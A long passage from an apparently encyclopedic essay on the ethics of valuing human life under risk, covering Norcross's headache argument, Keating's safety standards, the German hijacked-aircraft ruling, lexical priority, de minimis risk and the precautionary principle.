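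Someone who thinks that life is infinitely valuable will refuse the first step. This implies that one death is worse than the severe mutilation of every sentient being in the universe, which Norcross doubts anyone can believe after serious thought. Refusing a later step seems even less plausible to him, because it implies that some injury short of death is worse than any number of slightly milder ones. One could also accept every step but deny that if A is worse than B, and B is worse than C, then A must be worse than C. A trolley driver who must choose between one death, a million broken legs and ten billion headaches may then find that every choice is worse than one of the others.

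Norcross also thinks most people already accept something similar. A national speed limit of 50 miles an hour would save many American lives, and the main drawback would be longer journeys. Yet few people think the government is obliged to impose it. Norcross considers several possible differences between this and the headache case. One is that drivers may accept the risk, but he replies that children and pedestrians often have no real choice. Another is that a government that allows faster driving doesn't intentionally kill anyone, but he thinks the headache case is just as troubling when it involves letting someone die instead of killing them. In his example, Fred has the only cure for an outbreak of hour-long headaches in a nearby town and is hurrying to catch a train there. He passes a drowning baby and will miss the train if he saves her. Most people think Fred must save her, however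 many headaches he could have cured.

*Great harms from small benefits grow* (Norcross 1998) gives a shorter argument from small risks. It is better for one person to die than for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death (a micromort), which amounts to five expected deaths. It is also better for those five million people to run that risk than for each of them to have a moderate headache for 24 hours. So one death is better than five million day-long headaches. Fewer headaches can also outweigh a life. With a VSL of $10 million, avoiding a micromort is worth $10, so a million headaches are enough if each person would pay $11 to avoid one.

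Dorsey (2009), in *Headaches, lives and value*, replies that losing a good life is worse than any number of headaches. This is lexical priority, a ranking in which no amount of a lesser good can make up for the loss of a higher one. Dorsey defends it with an account of human wellbeing. It is more modest than infinite value, because a life could still be weighed against serious suffering or the loss of freedom. But the priority has to begin somewhere in Norcross's sequence, and wherever it begins, it will treat two similar harms very differently. Small risks are also a problem, because if any chance of losing a good life outweighed any number of headaches, nobody should drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, since driving carries a small risk of death.

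Li (2006) argues in *Can Many Headaches Morally Outweigh a Human Life?* that the mistake is to assume that small benefits to different people add up. Each person in Fred's town has only one headache, so if Fred compares the baby's loss with each headache separately, he should save the baby. The speed limit is a harder case for this reply, because each driver saves only a few minutes, and comparing those minutes with a death would rule out the faster limit too. The result changes if we compare each person's prospects in advance, since a driver may reasonably accept a tiny risk to save time. This reasoning doesn't apply to the baby, who bears the whole risk and gets none of the benefit.

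This also suggests where to resist the argument from small risks. Its first premise is that a death concentrated on one person is better than small risks, spread over many people, that add up to five deaths. Someone who thinks people have a special claim against being left to bear a whole loss can reject that premise without holding that life is infinitely valuable. They can also accept that the one death is the better outcome, but deny that choosing the better outcome is always right. Norcross says people who believe in moral limits on killing can take this position, and so can someone who believes in a duty of rescue. Fred would then have to save the baby even if curing the headaches would do more good.

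## The case for protecting life without pricing it

If Fred has a duty to rescue the baby, it comes from what he owes her, not from a calculation. Some philosophers and legal scholars think public safety should rest on duties like this one, and they reject the choice between treating life as infinitely valuable and putting a price on it.

The American judge and legal scholar Guido Calabresi thought society was stuck with both insisting that life is beyond price and giving up lives for other benefits. People built a tunnel under Mont Blanc knowing that about one worker would die for every kilometre. When a *New York Times* editorial declared that no expense was too great for safety, Calabresi was tempted to reply that the paper must now be limiting its delivery trucks to five miles an hour. He thought the law handles this conflict through pretence. Society wants a carmaker to weigh the cost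 of a safer fuel tank against the deaths it would prevent, but makes the company pay punitive damages if it cites that calculation in court.

In *Pricelessness and Life* (2005), the legal scholar Gregory Keating argues that the law doesn't need this pretence. He accepts that governments must trade safety against other goods, but denies that they must do it as a market does, by giving everything a price and letting enough of any good outweigh any other.

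### No common measure

Two goods are incommensurable if no single scale measures both. Someone who won't sell a friend's secrets for $10,000 need not think that the friendship is worth more than $10,000, or that it is infinitely valuable. The same person may skip a visit to the friend because the train fare is too high. If the friendship had infinite value, it would outweigh any fare. Calling life "priceless" in the sense that it can't be measured on the same scale as money therefore leaves open how much to spend on protecting it.

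The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), argues that people should value different things in different ways. In her view, a market price suits only things valued for their use, such as tools, and not persons, who should be respected. Economists estimate the value of a statistical life (VSL) partly from the extra pay in dangerous jobs. Anderson objects that a worker may take such a job to support a family, without thinking that the pay makes up for the danger.

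In *Priceless* (2004), the economist Frank Ackerman and the law professor Lisa Heinzerling argue that nobody can buy the right to kill someone, whether for the VSL or any other sum. Economists can fairly answer that the VSL is only a price for small risks, but a regulator who exposes enough people to a small risk still expects some of them to die.

The philosopher Agnes Callard reached a similar view in a debate with the economist Tyler Cowen. Cowen's book *Stubborn Attachments* suggests that society should come closer to valuing lives at replacement cost, though Cowen doubts that this is the correct measure. As Callard restates the argument in Cato Unbound's *When Economics Fails* (2019), nobody should spend $1 million repairing a house that a builder could replace for $500,000, so nobody should spend $4 million saving a person when a new one costs $10,000. Callard replies that human beings,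 unlike houses, can't replace one another. A child's birth may be good, but the child doesn't take the place of a relative who has just died. Callard takes this to be what Kant meant by saying that people have a dignity rather than a price.

That is a good reply to replacement cost, but it doesn't show that the value of a life can't be measured. Broome also denies that a new person makes up for a death, yet he gives each life a finite value.

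In Cato Unbound's *We Have Lost Our Way in a Fundamental Manner* (2019), Cowen objects that governments have to choose between policies, so saying there is no basis for comparing lives is "simply punting". Callard answers in Cato Unbound's *Radicalism, Replaceability, and Bounded Obligations* (2019) with an example from teaching. She won't read drafts of her students' papers, but she will read a one-page outline and meet the student to discuss it. She knows that some students would learn more if she did more, and she thinks the value of what they would learn is beyond comparison. Yet she doesn't see herself as trading one student's progress for another's. She has decided how much she owes each of them. A government could likewise decide how much medical care it owes each person without asking what a life is worth.

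This shows that people can reach a decision without comparing the value of lives. But setting the limit may still require weighing demands on time and other resources. Callard refuses drafts partly because they would take too much time, and she found her present rule by trial and error. Patients also compete for beds and surgeons more directly than students compete for a teacher's afternoon, so deciding what each patient is owed will often determine who goes without care.

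Cowen suggests in Cato Unbound's *Two Ways to Value Human Life* (2019) that official values of life serve both to direct spending and to advertise a society's respect for human dignity. The second purpose may keep the values higher than they would otherwise be. Callard objects in Cato Unbound's *Human Lives Have Intrinsic Worth* that beliefs about dignity are either true or false, and that a government that professed them while spending on some other basis would be advertising falsely.

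### Hijacked aircraft

German law sets a much firmer limit than Callard's rule about drafts. In January 2003 an armed man in a hijacked plane circled Frankfurt's banking district and threatened to crash into the European Central Bank. With that incident and the attacks of 11 September 2001 in mind, Germany passed an Aviation Security Act, which came into force in January 2005. Section 14(3) let the defence minister order the air force to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop them. Six people challenged the provision, arguing that they flew often and might be on board such a plane. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 15 February 2006* (2006) declared it void.

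The Court held that the passengers and crew of a hijacked plane are helpless, and that by shooting it down the state would kill them "as a means to save others". This would treat them as objects and violate the guarantee of human dignity in the first article of Germany's constitution.

The Court held that a person's dignity has the same protection however little time the person has left, rejecting the argument by the law's defenders that the people on board were doomed anyway. It added that officials on the ground could seldom be sure the passengers were doomed, since they would rely on glimpses from a fighter jet and messages from a cabin crew under threat. It called the idea that passengers consent to the risk when they board "an entirely preposterous fiction". The Court accepted that the state also has a duty to protect the people on the ground, but held that it may do so only by constitutional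 means.

Suppose there are 100 passengers on the plane and 2,000 people in the tower it is heading for. If lives have equal and finite value, the total clearly favours shooting the plane down, especially if the passengers have only minutes to live. If every life is infinitely valuable, the two sides are equal. The Court did not rely on either calculation. It said that all lives are equally valuable, but also that the constitution allows parliament to limit the right to life. It also held that shooting down a plane with only the attackers on board would not violate their dignity, because they are responsible for the danger and can end it by turning away. Yet their lives are presumably as valuable as anyone's. (The Court struck down this power too, because the constitution did not let the federal government use military weapons in this way.) The judgment therefore limits what the state may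 do to innocent people, however many lives are on each side.

Lepsius explains in *Human Dignity and the Downing of Aircraft* that a law may limit the right to life if it serves a legitimate aim by proportionate means, but the guarantee of dignity allows no exceptions. By relying on dignity, the Court stopped parliament from authorising officials to balance numbers of deaths. Lepsius was surprised that the Court said so little about the duty to protect people on the ground, since the case was an ideal chance to clarify that duty. The people in the tower could reasonably ask why their deaths matter less because the state would be failing to prevent them rather than causing them. The Court also left open whether a minister who ordered the aircraft shot down anyway would be guilty of a crime.

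The ruling is of little use for ordinary safety policy, because a ministry that sets a speed limit expects deaths but doesn't intend them or use anyone's death to save someone else. Such policy needs a rule that permits some deaths, and Keating thinks American law already had one.

### "Safe" and "feasible"

Keating starts with a case adapted from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. A transmitter has fallen on a television technician during an episode of *Baywatch* with a billion viewers, and rescuers can save him only by stopping the broadcast for half an hour. At a VSL of $10 million, the viewers' interests would outweigh the technician's life if each viewer valued the half-hour at just over one cent. A careful analyst would not apply the VSL to a certain death, but Keating, like Li, objects to adding up many small losses. In his view, no number of disappointed viewers amounts to a death, or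 even to half an hour of agony.

He argues instead that people may put others in significant danger only for the sake of something comparable. Two harms are comparable if they disrupt a person's life to a similar degree. Death is comparable to quadriplegia, so the number of people affected matters in a choice between them, but death is not comparable to missing a programme. Keating finds this idea in two standards that US law applied to some serious risks in 2005.

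The "safe" standard requires regulators to reduce a risk until no significant danger remains, whatever the cost. Under the Food Quality Protection Act of 1996, the limit for pesticide on food must leave a "reasonable certainty" of no harm, with an extra margin for infants and children. Farmers can't argue that a looser limit would let them grow more. Keating defends this by arguing that in a rich country a bigger harvest only makes people richer, which isn't comparable to a serious disease. In a poor country, a bigger harvest might mean that everyone has enough to eat, which would make the comparison much closer.

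The "feasible" standard requires regulators to reduce a significant risk as far as the industry can manage and still survive. The federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) applied it to cotton dust, which causes a lung disease called byssinosis. About 35,000 people, or one in twelve current and former cotton workers, had the most disabling form. The industry proposed a limit for yarn manufacturing of 500 micrograms of dust per cubic metre of air, which would have left a quarter of workers with at least mild symptoms. A union proposed 100, but OSHA thought the industry lacked the technology to reach it. OSHA chose 200, although it expected that some workers would still fall ill. In 1981 the Supreme Court upheld the limits and ruled that the agency did not have to show that the benefits exceeded the costs.

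A feasibility standard can be very demanding. A court upheld a limit on coke-oven fumes even though the most modern plant in operation met it only a third of the time. The court reasoned that the industry could be expected to develop better controls. A rule can also count as feasible if it drives some firms out of business, as long as it doesn't threaten the industry as a whole.

A hypothetical example shows how these standards differ from a cost-benefit test. Suppose dust kills 40 of an industry's 50,000 workers every year, the VSL is $10 million, and the industry could spend up to $500 million a year on controls without collapsing.

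| Controls | Cost per year | Deaths per year | Cost of each further death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 40 | – |
| Fans | $100 million | 20 | $5 million |
| Fans and filters | $300 million | 10 | $20 million |
| Sealed machinery | $1.5 billion | almost none | about $120 million |

A cost-benefit test requires the fans but not the filters, because the filters cost $20 million for each death they prevent. The feasible standard requires both. The safe standard requires sealed machinery, which the industry can't afford, so the industry has to close.

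A feasibility test is sometimes less strict than a cost-benefit test. If the same industry could afford only $50 million a year, the feasible standard would require none of these controls, and 40 workers a year would still die. A cost-benefit test would count those deaths as a loss of $400 million a year. It would require the fans even if they bankrupted the industry, unless the closure cost society more than that. Keating acknowledges in a footnote that feasibility protects people less when the activity isn't worth its costs.

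Under the feasible standard, workers' protection depends partly on their employers' finances and technology. OSHA set the dust limit for weavers at 750 micrograms, nearly four times the limit for yarn workers, partly because controls in weaving might not be feasible even with massive spending. That is awkward for a standard justified as fair to the people most at risk.

### Does a price come back?

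Both standards have to allow some risk. The safe standard requires reducing risk only until what remains is no longer "significant". In a 1980 case about benzene, the Supreme Court explained that a safe workplace need not be free of risk, since few people consider it unsafe to drive a car or breathe city air. Keating adds that removing every risk would mean stopping every activity, which would ruin people's lives as surely as injury does.

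But that only shows that there must be a line, not where it should be. The 1990 amendments to the Clean Air Act used a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million, for the person most exposed, as the level above which the government had to consider further controls. Keating cites a history of this figure by Kathryn Kelly and Nanette Cardon. It began in 1961, when two scientists picked one in a hundred million at random. The US Food and Drug Administration adopted that number in 1973 and had changed it to one in a million by 1977. Whatever its origin, the threshold is a low one for each individual. Spread over 300 million people, though, a one-in-a-million risk still means 300 expected deaths. (Thresholds of this kind also cause trouble in decision theory.)

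Keating doesn't think a number alone can settle how significant a risk is. Fires are about equally likely in motorcycles and cars, at roughly one in a thousand, but he considers an exploding fuel tank a more significant risk in a family car, where it stands out from the other dangers. This makes sense if motorcyclists have chosen a more dangerous way to travel, but it makes less sense as a measure of how much protection a person deserves, since a rider who burns to death loses as much as a driver does.

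The feasible standard doesn't require precautions that would make an industry fail. Keating admits that losing a job is not comparable to losing life or limb, but he argues that if fairness required closing the cotton mills, it would also require closing every similar industry, which would leave workers worse off. This is persuasive for oil refining in 2005, but much less so for a small industry whose products have good substitutes. Keating himself is uneasy about the argument, because an industry survives when people will pay for what it makes, which shows that it is efficient but not that it is fair to its workers. He thinks courts and legislators can't judge the worth of every industry, and that the better remedy is a fairer distribution of wealth and rights, so that whatever survives in the market benefits workers too. Until then, he concedes, the market limits how far the standard can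 go.

The feasible standard limits what a regulator requires by what the industry can afford, not by a value placed on the workers' lives. The reasoning used for the Golden Gate Bridge barrier would imply that a regulator who requires the filters in the table but not the sealed machinery values a life at between $20 million and $120 million. That range describes the decision but doesn't explain it. If the VSL rose to $25 million, a cost-benefit test would start to require the filters, while the feasible standard would require the same controls as before. If the industry's profits fell by half, the feasible standard might no longer require the filters, even though the cost per death prevented hadn't changed.

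The trade-off is harder to avoid with driving. Keating estimated that an American driver had about a 1 in 80 chance of dying on the road over a lifetime. No single trip to the cinema seems worth a death, but he argues that people should judge the practice as a whole, and that giving up cars would be a serious hardship in a city like Los Angeles. This explains why driving may be legal, but not why the speed limit may be 65 miles an hour. In *Between absolutism and efficiency*, a later reply to critics, Keating (2019) says that driving would fall under the feasible standard if it counts as a single activity. People could still drive under a national limit of 40 miles an hour, so the standard seems to require one. Keating could answer that such slow traffic would disrupt normal life too much. But then someone has to decide how many hours are worth a life, even if they don't value either in dollars.

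The same reply deals with three legal scholars who had defended cost-benefit reasoning. Mark Grady argued that courts already use it, citing the case of a woman injured by a loud noise on her telephone after a power line fell on the telephone wire. The court rejected the precautions she proposed because they would have made the line more likely to electrocute pedestrians. Keating points out that the court compared two dangers and chose the safer option, without putting a price on either. Mark Geistfeld suggested protecting people's right to safety by asking how much money they would accept to bear a risk. Keating objects that people who have such a right can refuse to sell it at any price, and a single refusal could stop the risky activity.

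Dan Priel raises the most important challenge for public policy. He thinks the appeal of stricter standards comes from psychological quirks, and asks whether society should spend $500,000 preventing car accidents or heart attacks. Keating replies that hardly anyone ever faces that choice. Safety standards set out what particular people owe those they endanger. A manufacturer that sells defective gloves can't fulfill its duty to an injured customer by donating to cancer research, even if the donation would save more lives.

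This is convincing for manufacturers and employers, but less so for a highway department, which has one budget for many roads and owes the same care to the drivers on all of them. Keating allows some counting in such cases. If a government could require either reversing cameras or automatic brakes in new cars, but not both, he would let it use statistical lives to find out which would save more people. By the same reasoning, a highway department could work out which road should get a barrier first. It would still have to decide how many barriers to buy, and neither of Keating's standards is clear on that, because no industry will collapse if it buys one more and no road will ever be free of significant risk.

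## Whether infinite value can guide choices under risk

A highway department that believed every life was infinitely valuable would still have to decide how many barriers to buy, without knowing who will crash or whether anyone will. Nearly all safety decisions involve this uncertainty, so a belief about the value of life is useful to a regulator only if it yields an answer when a death is possible but not certain. Philosophers have argued since the 1970s about whether absolute moral claims can do this. Lee-Stronach (2018), in *Morality Under Risk*, lists many critics who think they can't, beginning with Robert Nozick in 1974, and replies that nearly all such claims can, given the right mathematics.

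### Infinity as a number

In expected utility theory, the standard theory of choice under risk, each possible outcome has a value for how good or bad it is, and the best choice is the option with the highest expected value. If a death has a value of minus infinity, any option with a chance of death above zero has an expected value of minus infinity, whatever else it offers.

Martin Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, gives the example of a doctor whose patient will die without treatment. Three drugs would each cure the disease, but the first causes a fatal reaction in one patient in five, the second in one in 100 and the third in one in 100 million. Any competent doctor would choose the third. But if a life has infinite value, all three drugs have an expected value of minus infinity, and so does giving no drug. Expected value theory permits any option that ties for best, so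 it would permit the doctor to give the first drug or let the patient die.

People usually call life infinitely valuable because they want more caution, but infinite value doesn't favor caution when every option carries some risk of death, since every option then has the same infinite expected loss. All dates for reopening New York in 2020 would have been equally good, and just as good as never closing it. Infinite value could still rule out an option if some alternative carried no risk of death, but real alternatives almost always carry some.

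The number of deaths also makes no difference, as in the hostage case, because two infinite losses add up to no more than one. Smith mentions that several orders of infinity would avoid this. Mathematics also has infinite numbers for which a fifth of an infinite quantity is more than a hundredth of it, and a defender who used them could conclude that the doctor should choose the third drug. But half an infinite quantity would then be less than the whole, and Jakobovits's argument that a patient's last hour is worth as much as a lifetime requires the two to be equal.

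### Comparing deaths first

Lexical priority ranks the options in the doctor's case correctly without infinite numbers. It gives each outcome two scores, one for deaths and one for everything else, and compares options by the second score only if their first scores are equal. In Smith's notation, a death is (−1, 0) and a headache is (0, −1). The three drugs then score (−0.2, 0), (−0.01, 0) and (−0.00000001, 0), and giving no drug scores (−1, 0), so the third drug ranks highest. Two deaths score (−2, 0), which is worse than one death, and a million headaches score (0, −1,000,000), which is better than one death.

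Smith thinks this also describes the moral idea better. In Smith's view, a headache doesn't count until people have taken proper precautions against loss of life, which is different from being infinitely less important than a death.

But even the slightest difference in the first score overrides any difference in the second. A drive to the pharmacy with a 1 in 100 million chance of killing someone scores (−0.00000001, 0), so it ranks below leaving one friend, or even a billion friends, with a headache. Dorsey's view faced the same objection over driving for aspirin. The objection is at least as serious for public bodies. Suppose one design for a road barrier costs $30 million, and another costs $30 billion and is expected to prevent one millionth of a death more. A department that compared deaths first would have to buy the second. Two real designs almost never carry exactly the same risk,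 so cost would almost never affect the department's choice.

Lexical priority rejects one assumption of expected utility theory, the continuity condition. Suppose the possible outcomes are gaining $10, gaining nothing and dying. Continuity requires that, at some probability of death, a gamble between gaining $10 and dying is exactly as good as gaining nothing for certain, so some smaller chance of death is worth taking for $10. Someone who accepts all the theory's assumptions can represent their preferences with a single finite score for each outcome, while dropping only continuity leads to a list of scores for each outcome, compared in dictionary order. Lexical priority is therefore consistent, and the case against it has to rest on what it recommends.

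Many people reject continuity when they first hear it. Katie Steele and Orri Stefánsson, whom Smith quotes, point out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Smith replies that they treat crossing the street and accepting a lottery with death as the same gamble because the probabilities match, which is justified only if expected utility theory is already correct.

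Stefánsson (2021) also argues, in *Continuity and catastrophic risk*, that some people who accept continuity in easy cases, where the outcomes are fairly close in value, can't also reject it for catastrophes. The argument applies to people who want to maximise a quantity that varies smoothly, such as lifetime income, and it assumes consistent preferences and a weak condition on trade-offs. It resembles Norcross's chain from death down to headaches.

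### Setting a threshold

The obvious repair is to give life priority only when the risk is large enough. Ettlinger's rule that a traveller may sail because most ships arrive does roughly this. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this repair fails, and names Jakobovits and Tendler among the people whose views have the problem.

According to Huemer, anyone who believes that one consideration always outranks another has three ways to deal with risk. With zero tolerance, any chance of the greater wrong rules out an action, which forbids almost everything. With maximal tolerance, the priority applies only when the wrong is certain, which is almost never. The third way is to set a threshold in between, but this can permit each of two actions while forbidding the two together.

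Frank Jackson and Michael Smith illustrated the difficulty in 2006 with a case retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*. Two skiers are heading down different slopes, and each will set off an avalanche that kills ten people unless a sniper shoots that skier. The sniper believes that killing a deliberate attacker is right and that killing an innocent person who is unaware of the danger is absolutely wrong, but can't tell whether either skier is innocent. Suppose shooting is forbidden when the chance of killing an innocent person exceeds 10%, and each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permissible on its own, but the chance that at least one of the skiers is innocent is 1 − 0.94², or 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

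This is the agglomeration problem, in which acceptable risks add up to an unacceptable one. Judging each shot separately doesn't solve it, because the sniper might have only one bullet that could hit both skiers. That single shot would carry the whole 11.6% risk, and it seems absurd for the number of bullets to matter.

Huemer's main example is the criminal trial. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe held that knowingly punishing an innocent person is always wrong. If courts had to be certain of guilt, they could never convict anyone. Suppose instead that courts may convict if the risk of punishing an innocent person is at most 1%, and that a country convicts only when the risk is 1 in 100,000. Each conviction is permissible on its own. But after about 1,000 convictions, the chance of having punished at least one innocent person passes 1%, and after a million the country should expect to have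 punished ten. If the 1% threshold applies to the whole series, it rules out any large system of criminal justice.

Huemer rejects the view that the later convictions are wrong because of the earlier ones, since a defendant's fate would then depend on irrelevant history. If the limit covers what each juror has done, a jury whose members had last year convicted a defendant whose guilt was doubtful might need 99% certainty, while another jury would need only 95%. If it covers what everyone has done, the standard of proof rises towards certainty with every trial in the country.

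An absolute rule against intentional killing still has to deal with uncertainty, even though people generally know what they intend. A soldier may intend to kill someone who is only probably an enemy, and the rule then needs to specify how probable is enough. The rule is also of little use for road safety, for the same reason as the German ruling on hijacked planes.

### A limit for each person

In 2008, Aboodi, Borer and Enoch replied to Jackson and Michael Smith that the threshold should apply to each potential victim separately. On this view, the sniper may shoot both skiers, because neither has more than a 6% chance of being wronged. Courts may also convict, as long as no individual defendant is too likely to be innocent.

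This handles many ordinary cases, though two risks to the same person can still be permissible separately and forbidden together. Huemer's more serious objection is that the rule doesn't depend on how many people are at risk. He imagines a soldier, Joe, who can end a war in one of three ways, each of which would save far more people than it killed. The limit is a 10% risk for any innocent person. Joe can shoot the enemy leader's brother, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent non-combatant. He can bomb a building with 500 people inside, with a 10% chance that they are all innocent. Or he can let a computer choose one of ten cities at random and destroy it with a nuclear missile, killing a million innocent people. If Joe had to choose between the shot and the missile, the rule would require him to launch the missile, because the shot exceeds the limit and each resident of the ten cities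 faces only a 10% risk.

Safety regulation can raise the same problem in a less dramatic form. Suppose the law forbids anything that exposes a person to more than a one-in-a-million lifetime risk of fatal cancer. A factory that exposes 1,000 neighbours to a risk of two in a million must close, although the expected number of deaths is only 0.002. But a pesticide that exposes 300 million people to a risk of exactly one in a million may stay on sale, despite 300 expected deaths. Limits on each person's risk can be a good way to stop a few people from bearing most of a danger, but they don't express well the idea that no benefit can justify a death.

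Huemer proposes giving the duty a large but finite weight, W, and weighting a probability *p* of violating it at *p* × W. Small risks then count for little, and many small risks add up to a large one without any sudden change in what is permissible. Life can still outweigh almost anything in ordinary circumstances.

### Lesser harms with a ceiling

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, defend the view that saving a life always comes before preventing headaches, using only ordinary expected utility theory. They let each further headache count for less. If the first headache counts 1, the second a half, the third a quarter and so on, the total never reaches 2. A death that counts 2 or more is then worse than any number of headaches, even though no score is infinite.

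The view also implies a threshold, so none has to be added separately. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points in total, and killing an innocent person is a loss of 1,000. Saving lives, however many, therefore never justifies killing someone for certain, but it can justify up to a 10% risk of killing someone. If relieving headaches has the same ceiling of 100 points and a death is a loss of 1,000, the drive to the pharmacy has an expected loss of one hundred-thousandth of a point, and relieving one friend's headache probably outweighs that.

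Smith objects that the billionth person's headache hurts as much as the first person's yet counts for almost nothing. When the benefits are already close to the ceiling, the theory also implies extreme caution about gambling for more, and it may rule out a policy that gives every person better prospects. Because the defence counts a death as a loss of exactly 1,000 points, it gives up the claim that life is infinitely valuable, and so should appeal to Dorsey more than to Jakobovits.

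### Ignorable risks and a pile of pills

*Moral priorities under risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2017) keeps the two scores and borrows another idea from decision theory. As Smith describes the proposal, people may ignore an outcome if its probability is below a threshold, which can depend on the stakes and on how much time there is to decide. Risk managers call such an outcome a de minimis risk, after a legal maxim that Smith translates as "the law does not concern itself with trifles". If a fatal crash on the way to the pharmacy is de minimis, the first scores are equal and the choice depends on the headache.

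Smith uses a pile of pills to show why ignoring chances below a threshold is unstable. Suppose the threshold is 2 in 100 million, and the pile holds 100 million identical pills. Ten contain poison and the rest cure headaches. Someone is about to pick a pill at random for a friend. The chance of poisoning the friend is 10 in 100 million, which is too high to ignore. But the chance of picking any particular poisoned pill is only 1 in 100 million. If we list the ten poisoned pills as separate outcomes, we may ignore each of them, and so ignore the whole risk of poisoning the friend.

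Grouping equally bad outcomes does not help if the first pill would kill one person, the second two people, the third three and so on. These outcomes are not equally bad, so we have to list them separately and may ignore all of them. Handing over a pill would then be wrong if it might kill one person but permissible if it might kill up to ten.

Listing outcomes as finely as possible is worse still, because each harmless pill also has a chance of 1 in 100 million, so every outcome falls below the threshold and nothing remains to compare. Lee-Stronach anticipated this problem and proposed ignoring an outcome only if it is improbable compared with the most likely outcome. Since all the pills are equally likely, none would be ignored. But Smith proves that describing the other outcomes more finely can still change which ones are ignored. A company defending a chemical could exploit this by dividing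 "death from exposure" into enough separate diseases.

### Abnormality instead of probability

Smith's own solution is to decide which risks we may ignore by how abnormal the outcome would be. An outcome is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. If a sober driver in a working car kills someone on a short trip, we expect to hear that the brakes failed or that a pedestrian ran into the road. If someone picks a pill at random from a pile and gets a poisoned one, that needs no special explanation, because some pill had to be picked.

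Dividing an outcome into parts doesn't change how abnormal it is. Smith imagines someone who walks unprotected into a quarantine ward and has an 80% chance of infection within the hour. Spread evenly over 3,600 seconds, that is about 1 in 4,500 for each second. A probability threshold might let the visitor ignore the risk in each second, and so ignore the whole risk of infection. But infection in any given second would be no more surprising than in any other, so on Smith's account the visitor may not ignore the risk in any of them.

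The full procedure is to discard the outcomes that are too abnormal, adjust the probabilities of the rest, and then compare deaths before headaches. This always leaves at least one outcome, and Smith proves that beyond a certain point finer descriptions stop changing the result. The procedure permits the drive to the pharmacy but never permits handing over a pill from the pile, even if only one pill in a billion contains poison.

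Many people do think this way. They would drive across town to get aspirin for a friend but refuse to give the friend a random pill from that pile, even if the pill were statistically safer than the drive. This attitude may not be reasonable. Death in a crash is just as final as death from a pill, and someone who refused the pill to protect life, then made the more dangerous drive instead, would have increased the risk to life.

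Smith admits that the account could allow people to ignore a very probable outcome, because such an outcome can still be abnormal. He suggests that a stricter threshold could deal with these cases when the stakes are high, but otherwise leaves the problem for later work.

### Objections to ignoring risks at all

In *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020), Björn Lundgren and Orri Stefánsson argue that a theory of how to choose should not include any rule for ignoring sufficiently small risks. Their first objection is that any particular threshold seems arbitrary. If a lifetime risk of one in a million is too small to consider, it is hard to see why a risk of 1.00001 in a million isn't. A vague threshold avoids that question, but the right threshold also seems to depend on how many people face the risk. A 1 in 10,000 risk of death may be negligible in a village of 100, but it means 100 expected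 deaths in a population of a million.

That leads to a dilemma about who should apply the principle. Suppose a chemical gives each person a one-in-a-million chance of death, and 500 towns of 10,000 people each decide whether to allow it. In each town the chance of any death is about 1%, and every council might reasonably ignore that risk. But across all 500 towns the expected number of deaths is five and the chance of at least one is over 99%, so together the councils have ignored a nearly certain death.

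Judging a chemical's risk for the whole population seems to be the answer, but a regulator would have to include everyone the chemical will ever affect, along with the other chemicals that regulators are likely to approve later. Lundgren and Stefánsson doubt that anyone could do this, and ignoring small risks was partly meant to save work.

Lundgren and Stefánsson (2023) raise three more objections to Smith's theory in *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*. The first is that ignoring a risk can make a worse option look equally good. If two medicines are identical except that one has a very abnormal fatal side effect, someone who ignores the side effect has no reason to prefer the safer medicine. Smith replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory* that the ignored risks can be brought back to break ties. This reply solves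 the problem with little drawback for the theory.

Their second objection is that some abnormal conditions are cheap to treat, so it would be foolish to ignore them. Smith replies that abnormality depends on the evidence. Someone with a tick bite or a rash shouldn't ignore Lyme disease, but a person with no symptoms and no known bite can surely book a holiday without considering it. This reply is convincing for one traveller, but a health service with ten million such patients can be confident that some of them have the disease.

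The last objection is that the theory lets people ignore the most severe dangers. Lundgren and Stefánsson's example is a building material that gives off unusually high levels of radon, a radioactive gas. Smith says that knowing the average level is low wouldn't make a high reading abnormal, though a clean test of that particular material would. He does accept that people may sometimes ignore extreme outcomes. Driving to one supermarket instead of another might slightly raise the chance of hitting a diplomat's car and so starting a nuclear war, and he thinks a sensible shopper should compare prices instead. (Losses that are finite but enormous create this difficulty even for people who reject infinite value.)

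### Precaution and the extra patient

Some writers would apply lexical priority only to catastrophes. The precautionary principle holds, roughly, that governments shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious threats. In *Modeling the precautionary principle with lexical utilities*, Bartha and DesRoches (2021) turn it into a rule that compares options first by their chance of catastrophe and then by their ordinary costs and benefits.

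Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, applies the rule to a pandemic. Suppose a government decides that some number of patients in intensive care, say 5,000, would be a catastrophe. Its advisers agree that without a lockdown there will be at most 4,999, and that avoiding a lockdown will save billions. The government is about to stay open when an unreliable expert predicts 5,000, one more than the advisers' maximum. Because there is a small chance that this expert is right, under the rule no economic gain, however large, can now justify staying open.

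If "catastrophe" has an exact boundary, the rule is extremely sensitive, because one more patient can turn an acceptable outcome into a catastrophe. If there is no exact boundary, one more patient never makes that difference, so the government should accept one more patient in return for enough money, then another, and so on until the total is clearly catastrophic. The rule's preferences are then circular, because it prefers the original policy to the last one although it preferred each policy to the one before. The government could avoid this by holding that neither policy is permissible in borderline cases, but that would leave it paralysed, since it has to adopt one of them.

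Someone who believes that every life has priority avoids this version of the problem, because for them the first death already matters as much as the 5,000th, but they still face the version about probability. In 2008 a few critics, including the biochemist Otto Rössler, warned that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole and end humanity. They were almost certainly wrong, but a reasonable person might have raised their estimate of the risk by a tiny amount after hearing them. That increase would have been enough to stop the experiment if there were no threshold below which risks could be ignored. With a threshold, the experiment could go ahead, but one more professor agreeing with Rössler could raise the estimate above the threshold and stop it. Stefánsson points out that the theories of Lee-Stronach and Smith also have sharp boundaries of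 this kind.

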